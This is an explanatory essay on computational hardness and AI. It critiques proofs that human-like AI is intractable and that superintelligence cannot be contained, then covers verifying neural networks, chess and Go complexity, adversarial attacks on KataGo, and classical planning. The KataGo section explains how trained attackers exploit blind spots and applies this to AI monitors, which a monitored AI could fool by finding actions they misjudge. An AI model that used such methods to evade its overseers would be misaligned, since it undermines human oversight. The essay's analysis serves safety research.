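SAT solvers finish many industrial formulas even though no known method is fast on every formula. The same difference between solving one instance and solving every instance matters for two published proofs about AI. One group concludes from its proof that machine learning cannot produce human-like thought in any realistic time. Another concludes that nobody can reliably contain a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. The mathematics is correct in both cases, but each theorem covers something other than what the group applies it to.

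### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the argument about learning in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of what people do in different situations. Ingenia has error-free data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. People might display only some of these in a given situation, and those form the smaller set *B*ₛ. Ingenia can draw pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution *D*, and has room to store a program of length *K*. The problem, which the authors call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* no longer than *K* such that, for a situation drawn at random from *D*,

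Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the success rate of random guessing, so *A* has to beat chance by ε. Ingenia needs to find such a program only with some probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ may be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. For example, if people might do 5 out of 100 possible things in each situation, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. With situations of 1,000 bits and ε = 1/*n*, the program would need to succeed 5.1% of the time.

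The theorem is that no method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Its proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which supplies samples of an *n*-bit string *x* paired with a single bit *y*, a number *k*, and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of size at most *k* always predicts *y* correctly from *x*.
- No program of size at most *k* predicts *y* with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. For large *n* this is barely distinguishable from tossing a coin.

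The task is to tell which. The two cases could hardly be further apart, yet Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. Now suppose that some fast method *M* solved AI-by-Learning. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string *x* as a situation and its bit *y* as the only human-like response, and set *K* = *k*. Random guessing now succeeds half the time.
2. Run *M* on samples to get a program *A*, stopping *M* if it exceeds its time limit.
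3. Test *A* on fresh samples and record how often it predicts the bit.
4. Repeat many times and keep the best score. If it is clearly above one half, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no short program beats chance.

If a perfect program exists, repeated runs of *M* will eventually return one that beats chance, which cannot happen if no short program beats chance. With *n* = 100 and both ε and δ equal to 1/100, the probability that *M* fails in all of 500 runs is less than 1%, and a million test samples per run are easily enough to distinguish 51% from 50%. A fast *M* would therefore give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem.

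Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that present systems are "decoys". They also apply the conclusion to individual capacities such as language and reasoning. Dividing the work would not help, they argue, because engineers who could efficiently build and combine the parts would have an efficient method for building the whole. They attribute the apparent success of existing systems to undemanding tests.

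That explanation is hard to reconcile with how little the theorem requires for success. At the lengths of text people have tried, a language model meets the requirement if it predicts the next word of human writing better than a random pick from the dictionary. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which is asymptotic. NP-hardness alone also doesn't establish that the computing resources needed are "astronomical".

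### Whose behaviour the proof describes

Guerzhoy (2024) raises the central objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr Ingenia, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The samples in step 2 come from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe as somewhat unnatural and unconnected to human cognition. A method that learned well from data about people might learn nothing from those samples, and then the reduction would fail.

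A proof about people would have to translate every Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle into data that people could have produced, and nobody has done this. The existing proof shows that no efficient method can learn from arbitrary data, and theorists have known versions of that result since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to other tasks. The proof still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, because it assumes nothing about *D* except that a computer can sample it. Yet neural networks learned to label ImageNet well in 2012. The proof also still works if the task is to tell pictures with an average brightness above 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from darker ones, which a few lines of code can do and a learner can work out from examples. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula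 hard because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether it has only two variables per condition, which would make it easy.

Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, but it does not establish one. Ingenia has better data and a lower target than any real engineer, but also has to cope with every distribution, while a real engineer faces only one. Ingenia's task could therefore be harder overall than the real one.

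The size limit also matters. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of size *k* beats chance, but a program of size 10*k* might be perfect. The reduction therefore needs a learner that finds programs as short as the limit, however tight the limit is. It doesn't rule out an efficient learner that finds good programs somewhat longer than the shortest ones, and engineers routinely train networks far larger than necessary.

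### What the authors can say in reply

Van Rooij and colleagues do have a reason to think human behaviour is unusually hard to learn. People can produce an unlimited variety of thoughts and sentences, and with pen and paper they can in principle carry out any program. Records of their behaviour might therefore include the output of programs, such as ciphers, that no learner could infer.

Guerzhoy doubts that this rescues the theorem. Someone working through a long program writes down the intermediate steps, and a learner who sees them has a much easier job. Without those steps, the job can become impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, no person or AI can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message. An AI that failed at this would therefore be no less human-like.

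According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers the restriction to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently important. Human behaviour presumably meets this restriction, if brains are a kind of computer. But the labels for bright and dark pictures meet it too, and a distribution isn't necessarily a hard case just because it belongs to a class that contains hard cases.

In 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the result for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They predict that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. The main text relies on the 2024 theorem and doesn't address the objection about its distribution. Some of its other arguments don't depend on the theorem, such as that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. Radboud University's announcement of the article illustrates this with tide tables, which people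 used long before they knew what caused the tides. Similarly, an AI that imitated people perfectly could still fail to improve psychologists' understanding of how people think.

The theorem also counts against any claim that a learning method can work on all data. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. A repaired proof that it is intractable would need a mathematical definition of "human-like" and would have to account for *inductive biases*, the built-in assumptions that suit a learning method to some kinds of data. For example, convolutional networks learn easily from photographs because their design is based on the assumption that nearby pixels are related.

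*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) also argues that a physical process on Earth has already produced organisms with human-level language, so if producing them is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a good reply to the claim that no efficient process could make such a mind. It has less force against a claim about learning from data, because evolution did not work from records of human behaviour and had billions of years.

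### The containment proof

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply an impossibility result to the people guarding an AI. They make the generous assumption that someone has defined harm precisely, and ask whether a guard could then prevent it. The guard needs a function Harm(program, input) that always finishes and correctly determines whether running the program on that input will harm people. The guard blocks harmful runs and allows the rest.

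To show that no such function exists, they define a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program *T* and some data *I* as input. HaltHarm runs *T* on *I* in isolation and, if *T* finishes, carries out a routine that harms people. It is therefore harmful exactly when *T* halts on *I*. An algorithm that could decide, for every input, whether HaltHarm is harmful would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

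For example, suppose *T* searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. To decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous with this *T*, the guard would have to settle the conjecture.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the HaltHarm argument to a superintelligence by assuming that the AI can simulate any program on any input and has at least one way to harm people. This makes their result stronger than a statement about all possible programs. HaltHarm is a single program and only its input varies, so even for one fixed and fully known AI, there may be no method that correctly determines for every input whether the AI will harm people.

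They also invoke *Rice's theorem*, which extends Turing's result from halting to behaviour in general. If some programs have a given property and others lack it, and the property concerns what a program computes, such as "never outputs a launch code", then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof resembles the one for HaltHarm. If a program that never outputs anything lacks the property and some program *G* has it, we can build a new program that runs *T* on *I*, ignores the result, and then does whatever *G* does. The new program has the property exactly when *T* halts on *I*, so a reliable test for the property would solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property instead, the same construction works with a *G* that lacks it.

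Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, as applying to any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), when it applies only to properties of the machine's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that anyone can check whether a machine has at most 100 states by counting the states in its description. This matters for safety because an engineer can often replace a question about behaviour with a stricter one about code. For example, whether a program will ever delete a file is undecidable in general, but a single search may show that the program contains no instruction that can delete a file, which means it never will.

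### From every case to this one

The Ingenia theorem shows that no efficient learner works for every distribution, and van Rooij and colleagues infer that none works for human behaviour. The containment proof shows that no guard judges every program and input correctly, and Alfonseca and colleagues infer that none can contain a superintelligence. Both groups reason that because no method works for every case, none works for the particular case they discuss. A reader who rejects this reasoning in one argument has to reject it in the other.

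An example that Alfonseca and colleagues use to support their case shows how the step can fail. *Busy beavers* are the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify them at every size. The paper reports that even among machines with just five states, there were about 40 that nobody had managed to prove run forever, and it suggests that inspecting a superintelligence would be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. It confirmed that the champion mentioned in the paper, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, is the true one. Those 40 or so machines could be settled even though the general problem is undecidable, but larger machines remain much harder.

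The guard's task is also stricter than safety requires. Under the paper's definition, the guard must both block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A guard that may block harmless programs doesn't have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, because it can refuse any program that ends with a routine for harming people. Gumbau Mezquita describes the choice as a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and tractable. Engineers who want certainty usually give up completeness and accept that some safe systems will be rejected.

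Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification, in which people or computers prove that a program meets a specification. They set it aside because it handles only restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a *Turing-complete* language, one that can express any computation. But a program written in such a language can still be simple enough to verify. In 2009, Gerwin Klein's team proved that the operating-system kernel seL4, about 8,700 lines of C, a general-purpose language, does what its specification requires. They could do this because they wrote the kernel with the proof in mind.

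Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of unverified programs every day and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, since a superintelligence might look for ways around its safeguards and a phone app does not. But it rests on the goals and abilities such an AI might have, and the halting problem adds little to it. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), concludes more modestly that theorems of this kind rule out 100% guarantees of security. Even this is true only if a safeguard must handle any program it is given.

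### Building systems that can be checked

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue from Rice's theorem that no general method can check whether an arbitrary AI has a desired property. They conclude that engineers should instead build AIs from components that provably have the property, combining them only in ways that preserve it. Engineers could build an unlimited number of systems this way without a general-purpose checker.

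An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps for each input. For any model that halts, Melo and colleagues propose adding a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each output. The system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default, so it releases only outputs the judge accepts, whatever the model does internally.

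Loops can undo this. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it emits an end marker, which might never come, so its operators impose a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly could also run forever, so Melo and colleagues would give it an overall step limit too. The limit makes questions about the agent decidable, but it doesn't make the agent safe. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. A judge that checks one output at a time may also approve a series of harmless-looking steps that together do damage.

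One could try to prove in advance that all of a network's outputs are acceptable, instead of filtering them. Since the network always halts, one can in principle test every input. But a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 8 bits per pixel has 2^6272 possible values, too many to test. Some methods avoid testing every input, but exact verification is NP-hard in the worst case.

The reason is that networks can encode 3-SAT. A common type of network unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Represent each variable of a formula by an input between 0 and 1. The condition "A or not B or C" becomes the score

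1 − max(0, B − A − C),

which is 0 when B is 1 and the others are 0, and 1 for every other true-or-false setting. For each variable, also add a term such as |1 − 2A|, which two units can compute and which reaches 1 only if A is exactly 0 or 1. With *m* conditions and *v* variables, the total can reach *m* + *v* only if some true-or-false setting meets every condition. A verifier that could always determine whether a network's output can reach a given value would therefore solve 3-SAT.

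Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this kind of verification is NP-complete. They also verified properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 such units. Every unit is either on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, and within one pattern the network is a linear function that is easy to check. Their verifier skipped most of the patterns by working out which units must stay on or stay off for all the inputs being checked. By the early 2020s, verifiers could handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters (a network's adjustable numbers). These verifiers prove only narrow properties, typically that no slight change to the pixels of one picture will change its label. Large language models have thousands of times more parameters, and no one has a formal definition of harm to check them against.

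Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AIs to finite, halting machines helps less than Melo and colleagues hope. Checking a property of one fixed finite system is decidable but can be PSPACE-hard, and checking it across *all* finite systems is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. An operator normally needs a guarantee only for the system actually running. Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AI able to rewrite itself may turn into any other system, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. On this view, only an AI whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee.

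That last claim doesn't follow. A program could answer every question with a number from 0 to 10 and, at each revision, add one to all its answers, with 10 becoming 0. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but we can prove in one line that every future version's answers stay within that range. Similarly, a self-modifying AI could be free to rewrite everything except a verified filter on its outputs, as long as it cannot alter or bypass the filter.

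Worst cases become a practical concern when an AI writes code that an overseer has to check, such as the code for its own next version. Nobody may be able to prove in a reasonable time that the new version is safe, or find the flaw if it is unsafe. An overseer can reject every version that comes without a proof of safety, but the rejected versions may include the most useful ones.

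## Chess and Go: superhuman play in games that are hard to solve

Machines beat the best human players at chess and Go, so these games are a good test of the argument that computational hardness limits AI. In the early 1980s, theorists proved that both games are hard in a stronger sense than 3-SAT.

### What theorists proved

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on *n* by *n* boards, with more pieces as the board grows. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position, in any number of moves, is EXPTIME-complete.

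Exponential time is enough because a computer can list every position. Each of the *n*² squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements, each with White or Black to move. The computer marks every position in which Black is in checkmate. It then works backwards, marking each position where White can move to a marked one or where every Black move leads to a marked one, until it finds no more.

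Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed that no algorithm can be much faster by translating an abstract game into chess. Theorists already knew that this game, in which two players take turns changing true-or-false variables in a formula, was EXPTIME-complete. The resulting chess positions look nothing like the ones that players reach.

Unlike an NP-hardness result, this result needs no unproved assumption, because P and EXPTIME are known to differ. The proof resembles Turing's argument about halting. It uses a program D that takes the text of any program, *n* characters long, runs that program on its own text for up to 2ⁿ steps, and gives the opposite answer. A polynomial-time program finishes within 2ⁿ steps once its text is long enough, and adding blanks can make any text long enough. D therefore disagrees with every polynomial-time program on at least one input, so no polynomial-time program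 can solve D's problem, although D solves it in exponential time. D's problem translates into *n*×*n* chess, so *n*×*n* chess has no polynomial-time algorithm either. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 does not affect this result.

Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that Go is PSPACE-hard, and J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that it is EXPTIME-complete with the Japanese *ko* rule. That rule forbids a player from immediately retaking a stone if that would restore the previous position, but it allows longer cycles, so a game can last for exponentially many moves. Even parts of the game are hard on large boards. Wolfe's *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* proves that endgames are PSPACE-hard even when they have already split into small separate areas, and notes that *ladders*, simple chases that beginners learn to read, are PSPACE-complete.

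Small changes to the rules weaken these results. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A similar limit on larger boards keeps games to polynomial length, which puts the problem in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ. Robson's proof for Go also fails under *superko* rules, which forbid the return of any earlier position.

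### Why the ordinary board is a separate question

As with draughts, the theorems don't apply directly to the ordinary 8×8 or 19×19 board. A fixed board has finitely many positions, so a finite table could list the right move in each. The theorems don't establish how large that table must be or whether some shortcut could replace it.

A game can have a huge number of possible moves and still be easy to solve. Fraenkel's example is nim, in which players take turns removing any number of matches from one heap, and whoever takes the last match wins. Moderately sized games of nim have more moves than chess, yet the winning strategy is easy. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and moves so that every column has an even number of 1s. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, and taking two matches from the heap of three makes it even. The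 EXPTIME result rules out a method this fast for chess generalized to boards of any size, but not for chess on the ordinary board.

Chess can be solved on a small enough board. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) shows that perfect play ends in a draw in Gardner's minichess, which uses a 5×5 board. Most of the work ran on consumer laptops, and a person can check the whole proof.

### Solving a game and winning it

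*Solving* a game means establishing the result when neither side makes a mistake. A *weak* solution also gives a strategy that guarantees this result from the starting position, while a *strong* solution does this for every position that can arise. A program can play better than people without either kind of solution.

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) describe how they weakly solved checkers (draughts). They worked backwards from the end of the game to evaluate all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the opening until every line the proof needed reached one of those positions. The forward search covered about 10¹⁴ of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions. They could skip the rest because a proof that Black never loses needs only one good reply to each White move. If every position offers *b* moves and the search goes *d* moves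 deep, in the best case this reduces the work from *b*^*d* to *b*^(*d*/2).

Their program Chinook was already much stronger than any human player by 1996, 11 years before the proof. In Othello, the program Logistello beat the world champion in 1997, 26 years before *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that perfect play is a draw.

| Game | Possible positions | Positions searched in the proof | Programs overtook people | Solved |
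|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts, 8×8 | 5 × 10²⁰ | about 10¹⁴ | by 1996 | 2007, draw |
| Othello, 8×8 | about 10²⁸ | about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1997 | 2023, draw |
| Chess, 8×8 | about 10⁴⁷ | none | 1997 | no |
| Go, 19×19 | about 10¹⁷⁰ | none | 2016 | no |

The figure for chess comes from the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), and other estimates range from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰. In both proofs, the number of positions searched was roughly the total raised to the power of two-thirds. If chess followed the same pattern, a proof would need about 10³¹ positions, and a million machines each searching 500 million positions a second would take over a billion years. Two games are weak evidence for a pattern, and a better method could change this estimate. Takizawa thinks chess may be the next game to be solved, but that it might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. *Elon Musk affirme que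 les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* (Dornbusch, 2026) reports Musk's bolder prediction that chess will be completely solved.

### How programs play without solving

A chess program can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops early and estimates who is ahead. It can also ignore moves that look bad. Chess positions offer about 35 legal moves on average, so following every line for 20 moves, ten by each side, leads to about 10³¹ positions. Following only the two most promising moves at each turn reduces that to 2²⁰, or about a million.

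AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned both kinds of judgement from scratch. For each position, its neural network produces a probability for every legal move and a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). The search simulates many continuations from the current position, favouring moves with a high probability, a good average value and few visits. AlphaZero then plays a move that the search visited often.

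To train the network, AlphaZero played against itself. After a game with result *z*, training adjusted the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

where π is the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and the sum runs over the legal moves. (The full formula also penalises large parameters.) The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, so the next search starts with better suggestions.

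*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program of the time. Chess programmers objected that the fixed minute per move and small memory allowance had handicapped Stockfish, but it still examined 70 million positions a second, almost 900 times as many as AlphaZero's 80,000.

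Today's strongest engines combine the two approaches. Stockfish 18 uses a small neural network to evaluate positions and can search more than 500 million of them a second on the best hardware. It is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo rating points stronger, enough to score about 56% in a match against Stockfish 18. Stockfish's developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

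These programs are heuristics, since no theorem guarantees that their moves are correct. If the network undervalues the only good move, the search may barely look at it. An older version of Stockfish made some errors of this kind in minichess, where it misjudged openings that the game's solution showed to be perfect. Ordinary opponents rarely reach such positions and may not know how to exploit them when they do.

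### Opponents trained to find the mistakes

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The attacker was trained much as AlphaZero was, except that it played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that used more search.

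The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of the games that followed.

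A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a flaw in KataGo's play itself. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

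This *cyclic attack* won all 1,000 test games when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but slowly. When KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

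Human amateurs beat the attacker, which had learned only how to reach positions that KataGo misjudges. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, even winning after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

Training by self-play did not remove the flaw, probably because the program's opponent is a copy of itself with the same weaknesses. Neither copy can exploit the ring, so the training games seldom expose the flaw.

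### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer added positions from the cyclic attack to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether this repair and two others would survive new attackers. For the second repair, they ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a new Go program on a *vision transformer*, a network design that relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's does.

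| Repair | Best new attacker's win rate at 65,536 positions a move |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built cyclic positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three of these attackers used variants of the ring. People see little difference between the variants and can defend against them equally easily, but the repaired programs had not learned to defend against the ring in general. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. A different attacker could get it to give away two stones for nothing. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

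The repairs did increase the computing needed for an attack. One new attacker used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into training the program from the nine-round training. It won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took relatively little computing. In the nine-round training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against enough varied attacks might eventually remove the weakness. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suspected that such training would only move the weakness elsewhere, and the researchers replied that it might.

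Finding weak spots has since come to take less effort in some settings. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs no trained attacker. It maintains a varied collection of starting situations, repeatedly alters them and keeps those in which an agent does worst. This is easier than what the attacker had to do in Go, where it had to reach a bad position through legal moves while KataGo chose half of them.

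### Who chooses the instance

Suppose a program errs in one position out of a billion and makes 100 moves a game. Against opponents who don't know where its errors are, it will make about one mistake in ten million games. But an opponent who knows of one such position and can steer towards it may win every game, so the program's average performance doesn't show how it would do against that opponent.

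Most practical tasks resemble the first case. Nobody arranges the weather or the traffic to defeat a particular planner, so a planner that usually performs well is good enough. (Planning without an opponent and games with hidden information raise further problems.) Rare cases matter once someone benefits from a failure and can influence the inputs. That person doesn't have to solve the general problem to cause a failure. Wang and colleagues' attacker, for example, never learned to play Go well, let alone perfectly.

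Someone who obtains a copy of a capable AI can practise against it indefinitely, then use the strategies that succeed to attack the original. Its developers can also look for these strategies before they release it. KataGo's developer made similar use of the attackers' game records.

An overseer that relies on a neural network to flag dangerous actions has the same weakness. The monitored AI would need only an action that serves its purpose and that the monitor misjudges, not better judgement overall. Practice makes such actions easier to find, so it helps to keep the monitor out of the AI's reach and limit failed attempts. Without further training, the attacker that had practised on KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But secrecy did not fully protect Leela Zero, because the Go expert who had learned the trick from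 the game records beat it even when it searched 100,000 positions a move.

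## Finding plans when everything is known

A warehouse manager deciding in which order to move crates has no opponent to allow for, unlike a chess or Go program. If the manager also knows where every crate is, and every move does exactly what it should, the only task left is to choose the moves. Researchers call this *classical planning*. Results showing that classical planning is hard also apply to any kind of planning that includes it as a special case.

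### States, actions and goals

A *state* is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. An *action* has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. The *goal* is a set of facts, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where all those facts are true. Researchers write planning problems in STRIPS, a notation from 1971, or in its descendant PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language).

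Suppose a truck is in Paris, a parcel is in London, and the goal is to get the parcel to Paris. Four actions, taken in this order, form a plan:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to London | truck in Paris | truck in London | truck in Paris |
| Load in London | truck in London, parcel in London | parcel in truck | parcel in London |
| Drive to Paris | truck in London | truck in Paris | truck in London |
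| Unload in Paris | truck in Paris, parcel in truck | parcel in Paris | parcel in truck |

*Satisficing* planning means finding any plan that reaches the goal, while *optimal* planning means finding the shortest or cheapest one.

### Short descriptions can force very long plans

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that the problem stays that hard even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The hardness proof encodes a computation as a planning task. Facts record what each memory cell contains, each action carries out one step of the computation, and a plan exists exactly when the computation ends in "yes".

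A polynomial amount of memory is enough because a planner can repeatedly split the problem in half. With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ possible states, so a plan that never repeats a state has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. To find out whether state B is within 2ⁿ steps of state A, the planner tries every state as a halfway point and checks each half separately, reusing the same memory. After *n* halvings only single steps remain, so the planner never stores more than about *n* states at once, although it may run for an extremely long time.

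Some tasks really do need exponentially long plans. Brafman and Domshlak (2003), in *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators*, describe one that amounts to a row of *n* switches, all off. Anyone can flip the first switch at any time. Every other switch moves only when the one just before it is on and all the earlier ones are off. The goal is to have only the last switch on. With three switches the shortest plan takes seven flips:

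000 → 100 → 110 → 010 → 011 → 111 → 101 → 001

With *n* switches, it takes 2ⁿ − 1 flips. At one flip a second, 60 switches would take about 36 billion years. This bound does not depend on any unproved assumption.

Yet each flip is easy to choose. At most two switches can move at any moment, and after the first flip, one of the possible moves undoes the previous one, so continuing takes no thought. The obstacle is the number of flips, which limits an AI as much as anyone else unless the AI can open the case and rewire the switches.

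Brafman and Domshlak trace the difficulty to how the parts depend on one another. They represent these dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from one component to another whenever the first must be in a certain position before the second can change. In the row of switches, arrows run from each switch to every later one. A planner can find a plan in polynomial time if the arrows form no loops, even ignoring their direction, and only a limited number point at any one component. Engineered hardware often comes close to meeting these conditions. The designers of a controller for NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft had it choose one action at a time, partly because they feared that computing whole plans would take too long. Brafman and Domshlak found this fear partly misplaced.

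### Any plan for the blocks, or the shortest

In Blocksworld, the field's standard toy problem, a hand moves one block at a time from the top of a pile to the table or to the top of another pile. A plan is always easy to find, because the hand can put every block on the table and then build the required piles from the bottom up. Each stage takes at most *n* moves for *n* blocks, so the whole plan takes at most 2*n*.

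Suppose block A is on block B and block C is on block D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Putting everything down first takes four moves: A to the table, C to the table, A onto D, C onto B. The shortest plan takes three: A to the table, C onto B, A onto D.

Two moves are not enough, because A can't reach its goal position until C is off D, and C can't reach its goal position until A is off B. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) calls this a deadlock. To break it, the planner has to put one of the blocks down temporarily. In a large problem many deadlocks overlap, and one well-chosen block may break several of them. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard because it requires choosing the fewest blocks that break all the deadlocks. Without deadlocks, a simple step-by-step method finds the shortest plan. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta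 and Nau, 1991) had already shown that the problem is NP-hard even when the goal fixes the place of every block.

Finding the shortest plan for rearranging blocks is NP-hard, but a simple method never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves. A block is settled if everything beneath it is already as the goal requires. Any plan must move every unsettled block at least once. A planner that leaves settled blocks alone, puts the others on the table and then rebuilds moves each unsettled block at most twice. An AI that could solve the NP-hard problem instantly would therefore at most halve the number of moves this method takes.

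### Why an airport is easier than the theorem suggests

Planning researchers test their programs on collections of related tasks, called *domains*. In the Airport domain, a planner directs taxiing aircraft along stretches of tarmac so that no two occupy neighbouring stretches. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2006) reports Malte Helmert's proof that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even if every aircraft has already landed and only needs to reach its parking place. The proof translates a puzzle about sliding tokens into an airport so crowded that the aircraft may need exponentially many moves to get past one another. Real airports have plenty of room for the few aircraft moving at any time, so typical instances are much easier.

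Other domains are easy even in the worst case. In one, the planner opens and closes switches to reconnect customers to a damaged power network. Helmert showed that an algorithm can find the shortest plan in polynomial time.

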